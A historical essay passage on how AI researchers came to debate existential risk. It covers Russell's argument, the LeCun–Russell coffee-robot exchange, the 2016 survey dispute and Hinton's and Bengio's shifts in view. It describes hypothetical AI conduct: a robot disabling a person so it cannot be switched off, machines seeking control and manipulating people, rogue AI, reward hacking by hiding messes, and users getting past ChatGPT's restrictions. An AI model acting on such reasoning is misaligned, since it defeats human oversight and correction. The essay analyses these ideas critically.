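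Hawking and colleagues identified Russell to newspaper readers as a co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Years later, the physicist Sean Carroll identified him the same way in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, on Preposterous Universe, and added that even he had the book on his shelf. Far more people must have heard of the textbook as Russell's credential than have read its pages on risk.

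### Russell's argument in steps

Russell made the argument in two essays for Edge, a website where scientists debate large questions, and at book length in *Human Compatible* (2019). It has six steps:

1. Researchers are trying to build machines that make decisions better than people do, and at some point they will probably succeed.
2. Under the textbook's standard model, the machine pursues an objective that people give it.
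3. The objective will leave out some things people care about, because nobody can list them all.
4. A machine that is good at its task will sacrifice what the objective leaves out whenever doing so helps.
5. The machine will also have a reason to stay switched on and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any objective.
6. A machine more capable than people could therefore do them permanent harm and resist their attempts to stop it.

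Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described a system that chooses the values of *n* variables but has an objective that depends on only *k* of them. He argued that it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and that people may care about one of those variables. "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," he wrote.

For example, suppose a farmer has 50 hectares of wheat and 50 of woodland. Their worth to her is √*w* + √*f*, where *w* is the area of wheat and *f* the area of woodland. She tells a machine to grow as much wheat as possible but forgets to mention the woodland.

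| Woodland the machine is able to clear | Wheat | Woodland left | Worth to the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hectares | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 10 hectares | 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
| 40 hectares | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 50 hectares | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The objective is equally wrong in every row. The farmer loses half of one per cent, which she might never notice, when the machine can clear only ten hectares, but she loses 29% when it can clear everything. So if Russell is right, a long record of harmless mistakes by weak machines is poor evidence about strong ones. The machine clears the trees only because wheat needs the same land. If the two did not compete for anything, it would leave the woodland alone, so the word "often" is important in Russell's claim.

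Russell's other Edge essay dates from January 2015, when nearly 200 public intellectuals answered the site's annual question (Bensinger, 2015, *What to think about machines that think*). In it, he proposed that machines learn what people value by watching them, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns something about how desirable coffee is to people, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell admitted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, but he was not pessimistic. He saw no reason why learning human values should be intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works, and he pointed out that companies selling household robots would have a financial incentive to solve the problem.

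*Human Compatible* combines this kind of learning with the uncertainty about human objectives that Russell and Norvig's textbook recommended a year later.

### "Philosophy" and "good old-fashioned AI"

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a few months after the article with Hawking, and argued for similar conclusions at much greater length. Bostrom is a philosopher, and many AI researchers held that against him. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who started a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013 with Yoshua Bengio as one of his supervisors, recalled in 2026 that AI researchers often dismissed the book as "philosophy". He wrote that virtually all of them were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation in the press. He also thinks the book started a valuable discussion, because researchers who would happily have ignored the subject felt they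 had to defend themselves in public.

Russell was an AI researcher, so critics could not dismiss him as a philosopher. If a lack of credentials was the main obstacle to taking AI risk seriously, his advocacy should have removed it. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Alexander called *Human Compatible* "crystallized proof" that top scientists took AI safety seriously. He thought it served this purpose better than *Superintelligence* because Russell knew the field from inside. Alexander said he was only half joking when he valued the book partly as an artifact, apart from its contents.

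Krueger remembers otherwise, writing that people in his part of the field dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher, meaning a specialist in symbolic AI. Krueger's colleagues worked on deep learning and thought they had moved beyond the methods in Russell's textbook. So they could accept that Russell was an eminent scientist and still deny that he was an expert on the kind of AI that mattered.

The label was wrong as a description of Russell's research. Inverse reinforcement learning is a machine learning technique, and Ng and Russell wrote one of the early papers on it in 2000. But people who used the label may have had a more reasonable complaint. Russell's argument concerns a machine that searches for the best way to achieve a stated objective, and in 2014 it was far from obvious that a trained neural network would behave like that.

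Krueger is a single witness who worked in one laboratory, has campaigned on the issue for years, and was writing about ten years after the events. He first recalled Russell's public warnings as coming after the publication of *Superintelligence*, then corrected himself and dated them to the 2013 panel. Other evidence confirms that many researchers dismissed the warnings, but not that they did so because they thought Russell was out of date. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, quotes Russell's own remark that some in mainstream AI dismissed them.

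Some senior deep learning researchers responded favorably to Russell. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an online question-and-answer session that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable", and Bengio said in 2019 that he liked the way Russell was attacking the problem. Krueger may have described the mood among his fellow students accurately, but not all senior researchers shared it.

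### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng gave the best-known dismissal in 2015, when he compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He knew the current technology, having built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu. He was arguing about priorities, since Mars might one day have too many people, but nobody can do useful work on that problem before anyone has landed there.

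Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars could be right even if every step of Russell's argument was correct, as long as the machines Russell described were a very long way off. In *Human Compatible*, Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. He argued that nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas the world was spending heavily to make AI more capable.

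Russell also denied that experts could be confident about the timing. His favourite example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The episode shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible. But nuclear fusion, which physicists have been trying to turn into a source of power since the 1950s, shows that experts can also be too optimistic for decades.

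Other critics thought the fear itself was confused. In *The Myth Of AI*, the talk to which Russell's first Edge essay replied, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) compared it to religious belief in a superior being at the end of days. He asked his audience to imagine cheap drones that kill people. He argued that it makes no difference to the victims whether teenagers or a program sends the drones, so society should control the drones and stop worrying about the program. That approach works when a dangerous device already exists and the authorities can locate it, but it works less well against a program clever enough to find means that nobody thought to control.

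In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, a response to Russell's book, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2019) objected that discussions of superhuman AI suffer from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". She argued that if intelligence includes common sense, a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would surely understand that its owner did not want everyone dead. Russell could agree and still worry, because a machine may understand what people want and have no reason to act on it.

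### The coffee robot

Russell argued with deep learning researchers on Facebook in the autumn of 2019. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that evolution gave humans and other social animals this drive because it helped them survive, and that machines, which didn't evolve, will not have it unless somebody puts it there. LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist and, with Hinton and Bengio, a founder of deep learning.

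When LeCun posted the article, Russell replied with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of the discussion that followed. The robot is rewarded only for delivering the coffee, there is a small chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and it has a button that disables the person. Russell wrote that the robot will press the button without any hatred, desire for power or instinct for survival.

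Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1% chance of stopping the robot. The robot's expected value is 0.99 if it leaves her alone and 1 if it can disable her without risk or penalty, so it disables her. Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If an attack has a 5% chance of ending the robot's mission, the expected value of attacking falls to 0.95, and the robot does better to leave her alone. LeCun replied that designers would put a safeguard in the objective. A penalty of 0.1 for disabling a person would lower the value of disabling her to 0.9, and the robot would again leave her alone.

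Both replies work in this example, but neither shows a mistake in Russell's mathematics. He claimed only that a machine can have a reason to disable people without any built-in drive to do so, which refutes the idea that danger requires such a drive. He did not show whether real designers would leave out the penalty, or whether the penalties they thought of would cover everything harmful a very capable machine might try. Zador's reply also depends on people being strong enough to retaliate, which they might not be against a much more capable machine.

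LeCun thought designers were extremely unlikely to omit safeguards, because they would have to be clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it a moronic objective without any. He said they could correct the objective when problems appeared and build specialised machines to defeat any that went wrong. He pointed out that societies had used laws to shape the behaviour of powerful organisations for millennia, and that engineers can change a machine's objective directly, which nobody can do with a person. He added that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had even the beginning of a design for an autonomous intelligent machine.

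The two men then drew opposite lessons from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and he treated this as an ordinary case of engineers noticing a bad side effect and fixing it. Russell replied that this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right that Facebook's managers had chosen a bad objective and had been able to change it. They disagreed about whether people would still be able to do that with a system much more capable than they were.

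LeCun eventually described the disagreement in much the same way. He thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective and that people must therefore be able to update it. They disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objective people could no longer change. Bengio, who had been trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If Bengio was right, part of the quarrel was about how much risk of extinction is tolerable, which knowing more about neural networks does not settle.

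Russell's tone may not have helped his cause. He had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms", which LeCun took as being called stupid, and he answered Zador with sarcasm about whether two and two make four. Nobody in the exchange said they had changed their mind. Still, by 2019 leading deep learning researchers were arguing with Russell in public about rewards and objectives, whereas in 2009 the AAAI panel had attributed fears about AI to futurists and novelists.

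### What had changed by 2019

Alexander had tried in 2015 to measure how far the change had gone. He was tired of articles that quoted Ng and LeCun and concluded that no real AI expert was worried, so he listed prominent researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its dangers. Besides Turing and Good, he named ten, including Russell, McAllester, Schmidhuber, Shane Legg (a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind) and Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher.

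The list refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher was concerned. It is much weaker evidence of how many were, because Alexander went looking for them and not everyone on it endorsed AI risk concerns. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, welcomed the prospect of robots as humanity's heirs. Sutton wanted society to prepare for machines that would not be under human control, but thought that ordinary people would inevitably matter less. Neither Hinton nor Bengio was on the list.

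Alexander did not think the field had split into two hostile camps. He wrote that sceptics and worriers mostly agreed that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish. He also quoted Russell's report that senior researchers who had never expressed concern publicly were privately taking the issue very seriously. The report may be accurate, but it is weak evidence because it is an advocate's account of private conversations, and researchers may have overstated their concern out of politeness to a distinguished colleague.

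Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, had no such campaign to defend. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he describes a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers within five years of the panel. In 2009, he recalled, the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception, because computers were starting to see and hear after more than 50 years. Deep learning, much more data and commercial money had also sped up progress. Selman did not list famous advocates among his reasons, but when he discussed what researchers should do, he credited Russell with the idea of making AI friendly by design.

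In 2016 a group of machine learning researchers found another way to make the subject respectable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its objective does not mention vases, or hide a mess from itself to earn its reward for a clean room. Both failures follow from the mismatch Russell had described between a machine's objective and what people want. But the paper presented them as accidents that researchers could study in existing systems, and argued that discussing them did not require extreme scenarios. Researchers who thought extinction was science fiction could therefore still work on these problems.

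Krueger recalls that this paper, and what he describes as the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference, gave the subject some legitimacy, and the open mockery mostly stopped. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say it sounded cool and tell him about their own work on computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried, they would say not really, because they mostly thought about their own research. He found this politeness almost stranger than the mockery, as if they were changing the subject to avoid hearing about a cult. By then Bengio, who had once thought the concern was nonsense, considered it valid for a few people to study, but not urgent.

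These researchers tolerated work on AI risk without agreeing that humanity was in danger. A workshop shows that a conference's organisers thought the topic legitimate, but not that other attendees shared the concern, and Krueger's strangers apparently did not. As credibility is defined here, AI risk concerns had gained some with these researchers, who no longer thought it absurd to work on them. But few had given the concerns much serious attention themselves.

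In February 2020 Russell gave a lecture titled "How Not to Destroy the World with AI" at AAAI's annual conference (Carnegie Council, 2020). Eleven years earlier, members of the association's panel had wanted to tell the public how unlikely such an outcome was. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had joined the Facebook argument a few months before the lecture, was the conference's general chair. She had called value alignment fundamental and still a research challenge, and had told Russell she was more optimistic about it than he was.

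## The 2016 dispute over what AI experts believe

Alexander's 2015 list of researchers, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, was a reply to a list by the writer Ramez Naam. Surveys are a better guide than such lists to what most researchers think, and by the autumn of 2016 two were well known. Their defenders drew opposite conclusions from them in *MIT Technology Review*, although the survey answers hardly conflicted.

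### Four groups, one questionnaire

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent out the first questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. Smaller polls had preceded it, including one by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s. About half of those who answered Michie's question on machine takeover called the risk negligible. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how opinion was distributed at the time of their survey (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Bostrom was also writing *Superintelligence*, and the invitation to the most-cited researchers said he would use the results in it.

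They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. (The later AI Impacts surveys set a higher bar, with machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.) Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist. Assuming that it would exist one day, they then estimated how likely it was that machines far better than any human in most professions would follow within two years, and within thirty. Finally, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

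The questionnaire went to four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised;
- participants in two Oxford conferences of December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks, one organised and the other hosted by Müller and Bostrom;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers;
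- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Of which existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
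| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The most-cited authors put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence ten years later than the whole sample did, but they put a 90% chance five years earlier, in 2070 rather than 2075. They were therefore not simply more sceptical than everyone else. The groups differed far more about what would follow. The typical AGI participant gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence, while the typical most-cited author gave 50%. Nearly half of the AGI participants thought that copying a whole brain in software might contribute a lot to reaching high-level machine intelligence, but none of the most-cited authors did.

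Müller and Bostrom put the pooled results in their abstract, including a chance of "about one in three" that the development turns out badly. That number depends heavily on who turned up. The first two groups received 36% of the invitations but supplied 115 of the 170 answers. Averaging those two alone gives about 36%, and averaging the Greek association and the most-cited authors gives about 20%. (Müller and Bostrom call the first pair "theoretical" and the second "technical", though by their own account the vast majority of AGI participants do technical work.)

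Refusals are another problem with the survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether non-respondents were more sceptical, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and two of those expected the machines earlier than the median for their group. Müller and Bostrom admit that this sample is very small. It also includes only people who gave in when asked again, so it is almost no evidence of what people like Dreyfus think.

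### Etzioni's question

By 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had sat on AAAI's reassuring panel of 2008–09, headed the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. That March, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the single question. After quoting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, it read, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

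Eighty fellows (41%) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016. He combined the last two groups to say that 92.5% of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded from this that the experts did not think it a threat to humanity. He also printed some of their comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* includes several of them. One fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries, "But not never." Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

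### The reply

Stuart Russell was one of the 54 fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years." He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) that Etzioni had completely misconstrued Russell's answer. The magazine introduced Dafoe as an assistant professor at Yale. He was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom headed, so neither man was neutral in the dispute.

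Dafoe and Russell's main objection was that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. The two surveys also did not conflict about dates. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level machines to become even 50% likely, so it was predictable that most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed would place superintelligence more than 25 years away. Bostrom thought the median dates in his survey leaned too early, and he had written in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

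Dafoe and Russell also disputed the complaint that people who warn about AI forget its benefits. They wrote that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not forgetting about cheap electricity.

In a conciliatory response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said Bostrom had graciously accepted a private apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his own article as contributing unique data to a question that scientists should settle with data, but he did not address the objection that his data were about something else. He said that he and his critics still differed on many details and that time would tell.

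### Dates and worry

That objection is correct, and Müller and Bostrom's table supports it. The philosophy and theory group and the most-cited authors gave similar median dates, 2048 and 2050, but the first group put the chance of a bad outcome at 35% and the second at 21%. The dates alone would have suggested that the two groups were about equally worried, though four groups are too few to establish a pattern. In 2017, Alexander noted on Slate Star Codex that earlier research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it risky.

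The answers Etzioni collected can only set an upper limit on how many fellows feared superintelligence. The 20 who said "never" presumably did not, but the results would be the same whether all of the other 60 were worried or none were.

Dafoe and Russell also overstated their evidence. They joked that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. But a surveyed fellow who thought it only 60% likely ever to exist could not say so, and would probably have picked a date. Their best figure, "more than half," comes from the 29 most-cited authors who replied, so it could represent as few as 15 people. The figure also combines outcomes that are merely "on balance bad" with existential catastrophe, to which this group gave an average probability of 8%. That average could hide wide disagreement, since two people answering 80% and 27 answering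 a little under 3% would produce it.

The same authors put the chance of a good or extremely good outcome at 60%, so Etzioni could fairly describe them as optimists. Russell could just as fairly reply that nobody would license a power station whose engineers put the chance of catastrophe at 8%.

"More than 25 years" doesn't clearly mean "no concern for now", because the category has no upper limit and includes fellows who expected superintelligence in 2042 as well as those who expected it to take centuries. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by Etzioni's logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that distant risks don't matter, but a weaker argument for acting early on AI. The early response to climate change is well known (emit less), while in 2016 it was much less clear what early work on superintelligence should consist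 of.

The central question in the disagreement is how long preparation takes. If superintelligence arrives in 2060 and people need thirty years to learn to control it, they must start by 2030. If they need ten, they can wait until 2050, provided somebody notices in time that superintelligence is near. Neither survey included a question about this. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Etzioni later proposed watching for warning signs such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and machines that formulate their own learning problems. He thought that a machine passing the full Turing test, in which it converses well enough to be mistaken for a person, would come too late to serve as a warning. This position is more defensible than the one in his 2016 article because it allows that the danger may be real and offers a reason for waiting.

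### Who counts as an expert

Etzioni polled AAAI's fellows as "the people who should really know". Dafoe and Russell replied by citing the responses of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, leaving out its conference participants. Both sides therefore relied on eminent, mostly senior AI researchers, and the two groups roughly agreed about dates. Müller and Bostrom describe their most-cited authors as older than the average academic, and AAAI's ten-year guideline suggests the same of its fellows. Many members of both groups had probably established their reputations before deep learning came to dominate the field, and younger researchers building the new systems were poorly represented in both surveys.

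It is also unclear whether AI researchers of any age are the right people to ask. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, compares them to television weather forecasters, who know a subject close to climate science and have traditionally been more sceptical about global warming than most other Earth scientists. Most AI researchers likewise work on systems with narrow abilities, but journalists ask them about general ones. The comparison is weaker because superintelligence has no specialists with measurements and tested models like those of climate scientists. In 2016 the specialists were people like those at the Oxford conferences, many of whom had presumably taken up the subject because they already thought it important. Their higher estimates may come from having thought longer about the problem or from the beliefs that led them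 to it, and a survey can't separate the two.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, want to widen the idea of expertise further. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about non-technical matters, such as whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can forecast a technology, and whether progress speeds up or levels off. If so, historians of technology are as qualified to answer these surveys as computer scientists are. That seems right for forecasts a century out, but it also lets anyone who dislikes a survey's results turn to another group of experts.

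### Why both sides wanted the experts

Dafoe and Russell wrote that *Superintelligence* was influential because of its explanation of the danger, not its survey data, and that Etzioni had missed this. They then devoted much of their reply to survey data, and research on global warming suggests they had good reason to. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* cites studies in which telling people about the scientific consensus increased both their belief in climate science and their support for cutting emissions. It adds that there was very little consensus about superintelligence.

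The White House also requested information on AI that year, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects passages from the responses. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and blamed prominent people from other disciplines for spreading the idea. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional body, complained about "celebrity non-experts". Both organisations claimed to speak for expert opinion as a way to protect research from what AAAI called "false perceptions of threat". Bostrom needed expert opinion to support his concerns, and a survey of AI researchers gave him an answer to those who dismissed his book as philosophy.

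The White House report came out in October, between Etzioni's article and his apology. It put general AI at least decades away, citing a consensus of private-sector experts, and said long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. Etzioni had made a similar inference, but the report added that sensible near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It also cited a survey in which half the researchers saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. That date matches Müller and Bostrom's pooled median, while the median for their most-cited authors was 2050. MIRI called the report very promising because it recommended investing in research on longer-term risks. Etzioni said the report had eased some of his worries about the media.

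Dafoe and Russell's reply has circulated under two titles, "Yes, We Are Worried" and "Yes, the Experts Are Worried". The first was certainly true of Dafoe and Russell themselves, but to support the second they needed 29 replies from Müller and Bostrom's survey.

### What later surveys did differently

It isn't clear that the exchange led to better surveys, since AI Impacts ran its first one in the same year, and Müller and Bostrom had already asked about dates and outcomes separately. But Dafoe, at least, carried the argument into his own research. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists him as a co-author of the paper on that first AI Impacts survey. He also co-wrote *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which asked 524 researchers about their attitudes as well as dates.

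Both of these surveys drew their respondents from people who had published at leading conferences, so the organisers could not fill the sample with their own guests. Alexander, who disclosed that the AI Impacts survey's lead author was his girlfriend, welcomed the change in that survey, which he said did not "oversample experts at weird futurist conferences". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods later criticised another group's survey partly because its organisers had selected the respondents themselves and had not been open about how. Selecting people by publication is fairer than inviting them, but it defines expertise by a convenient criterion. It gives a doctoral student with one paper on speech recognition the same weight as Russell and leaves out a philosopher who has spent twenty years studying AI risk.

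## Hinton and Bengio change their minds while LeCun does not

David Krueger's fellow students could dismiss Russell as a specialist in symbolic AI, but not Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI* (Bojić, 2025), a study of interviews with all three, notes that they started when neural networks were on the margins of AI. Hinton joined Google in 2013 and LeCun worked for Facebook, while Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio endorsed AI risk concerns, but LeCun did not.

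### What they said before 2023

Hinton had been pessimistic about AI for years. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation he had with Nick Bostrom at a 2015 conference at the Royal Society in London, where Hinton gave the keynote. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and counted himself in "the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he did the research, and Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. When the magazine's reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton answered that less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) listed him among ten researchers, meant to show that the concern was respectable.

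Bengio was calmer in a 2018 book interview that AI Impacts quotes. He said he wasn't concerned about the existential threat that Musk and Hawking had described, because such scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now". LeCun, interviewed for the same book, said the desire to take over the world goes with testosterone, not intelligence, and he argued the point at length with Russell the following year.

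LeCun rejected the argument that a very intelligent machine would be dangerous, while Bengio thought it did not apply to the machines he knew how to build. Hinton already accepted much of the argument, but thought the danger was at least half a century away.

### Hinton leaves Google

By the spring of 2023 Hinton no longer thought it would take half a century for machines to become more intelligent than people. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether this would happen, and that machines were now very close. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes a conference that May where he pointed out that large language models have far fewer connections than a brain, yet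 hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person.

His explanation was that digital copies can share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Engineers can train many copies of a network on different material and combine the changes to their weights. For example, if a weight starts at 0.50 in two copies, training on chemistry might raise it to 0.54 in one, while training on law might lower it to 0.48 in the other. The engineers then set it to the average, 0.51, in both copies and do the same for every other weight, so each copy gains something from both subjects. People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so a connection strength from one would be meaningless in another. Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know whatever any one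 of them has learned.

Bengio, who later adopted the argument, puts the speed of human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate it would take about 13 years to read out the weights of a small model with a billion 16-bit weights, while a ten-gigabit network connection could transmit them in under two seconds. The comparison is a little unfair to people, since a speaker can rely on what the listener already knows. Hinton also exaggerated when he said that whenever one copy learns anything, all the others know it. That is roughly true of training, but developers normally fixed a chatbot's weights before releasing it, so a fact that a user taught one copy did not reach the others.

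Sharing could explain how machines might overtake people, but not why they would be dangerous. Hinton's argument for the danger was close to Russell's, that machines allowed to set their own subgoals would seek more control because control helps with almost any goal. They would not need robot bodies, he argued, because they could learn from novels and Machiavelli how to manipulate people into acting for them. He said he had no simple solution. He told Lazarus (2023), in the interview *The godfather of AI*, that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite noticed because the aliens spoke very good English.

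Hinton resigned from Google partly because, as long as it paid him, he could not discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on its business. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he told Google of his decision in March, and *The New York Times* published the news on 1 May. He was not protesting against the company, which he called "very responsible". He said it had done nothing wrong in developing AI, and blamed competition between companies and countries. He was also 75, and in remarks to *MIT Technology Review*, which the blog post *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review* reproduces, he said he was getting too old for technical work that involves remembering lots of details. He added that he wanted to say good things about Google and would be more credible once he had left, which is also true of his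 warnings about AI.

Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that she was upset Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade in a powerful position. She was especially upset that he hadn't done so after Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. Mitchell was mainly talking about harms such as discrimination and hate speech. But if Hinton felt unable to speak freely while Google paid him, then silence from other company researchers is weak evidence that they aren't worried.

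### Bengio explains himself

Bengio describes his change of mind in unusual detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. He recalls reading a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for his own career, and that he went on believing AI research was on a good path.

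He says he was "somehow looking the other way" and gives several reasons for having resisted. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He assumed that machines so far off would work quite differently from current ones, so nobody could yet design safety measures for them. He also expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger arrived. He suspects the motive behind these reasons was that people want to think well of their life's work.

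This is good evidence of the limits of Russell's advocacy, since Bengio understood the argument and liked the approach but continued his research as before.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. Time's *Yoshua Bengio* describes a "visceral" reaction that took him all winter and much of the spring to come to terms with. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, although as far as he could tell its designers had mostly used more computing power and data. Bengio had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning required ingredients that existing systems lacked, and he had spent over two years working on a way to supply them. If scale had achieved this much without those ingredients, he thought the remaining gap might close quickly.

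In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says he used to think exactly like the people who want to wait until superhuman AI is better understood. He says ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his forecast from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, a range that begins in 2028. He gave the new range 95% confidence in the FAQ and 90% in the August essay, so it is only a rough estimate.

His main argument for the danger itself is in Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which he posted on 22 May 2023. It can be put in five steps:

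1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine.
2. A computer with human-level learning abilities would surpass people, because its copies could pool their experience and read far more than anyone can.
3. Researchers already know how to train machines to pursue goals, so somebody could build a superintelligent machine that acts on its own.
4. Such a machine could do catastrophic harm unless its goals strictly include human well-being.
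5. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, so somebody could build a rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known.

Bengio defines a "potentially rogue" AI as an autonomous one that could behave catastrophically, and he admits that the fourth step mostly follows from his definitions. The argument therefore shows only that a catastrophe is possible. To argue that one is likely, he relies less on accidents than Russell does. In his simplest scenario, one genocidal person learns how to build such an AI and does so on purpose. This is a problem for anyone who trusts engineers to choose sensible objectives, because the person choosing the objective wants to cause harm. Bengio notes that within months of ChatGPT's release, people had found ways around its restrictions on racist and violent speech.

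### LeCun's case

LeCun's view has barely changed since 2018. His latest interview on the subject, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), appeared on 1 October 2026. In it, LeCun called Dario Amodei "deluded". Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and is a prominent advocate of caution.

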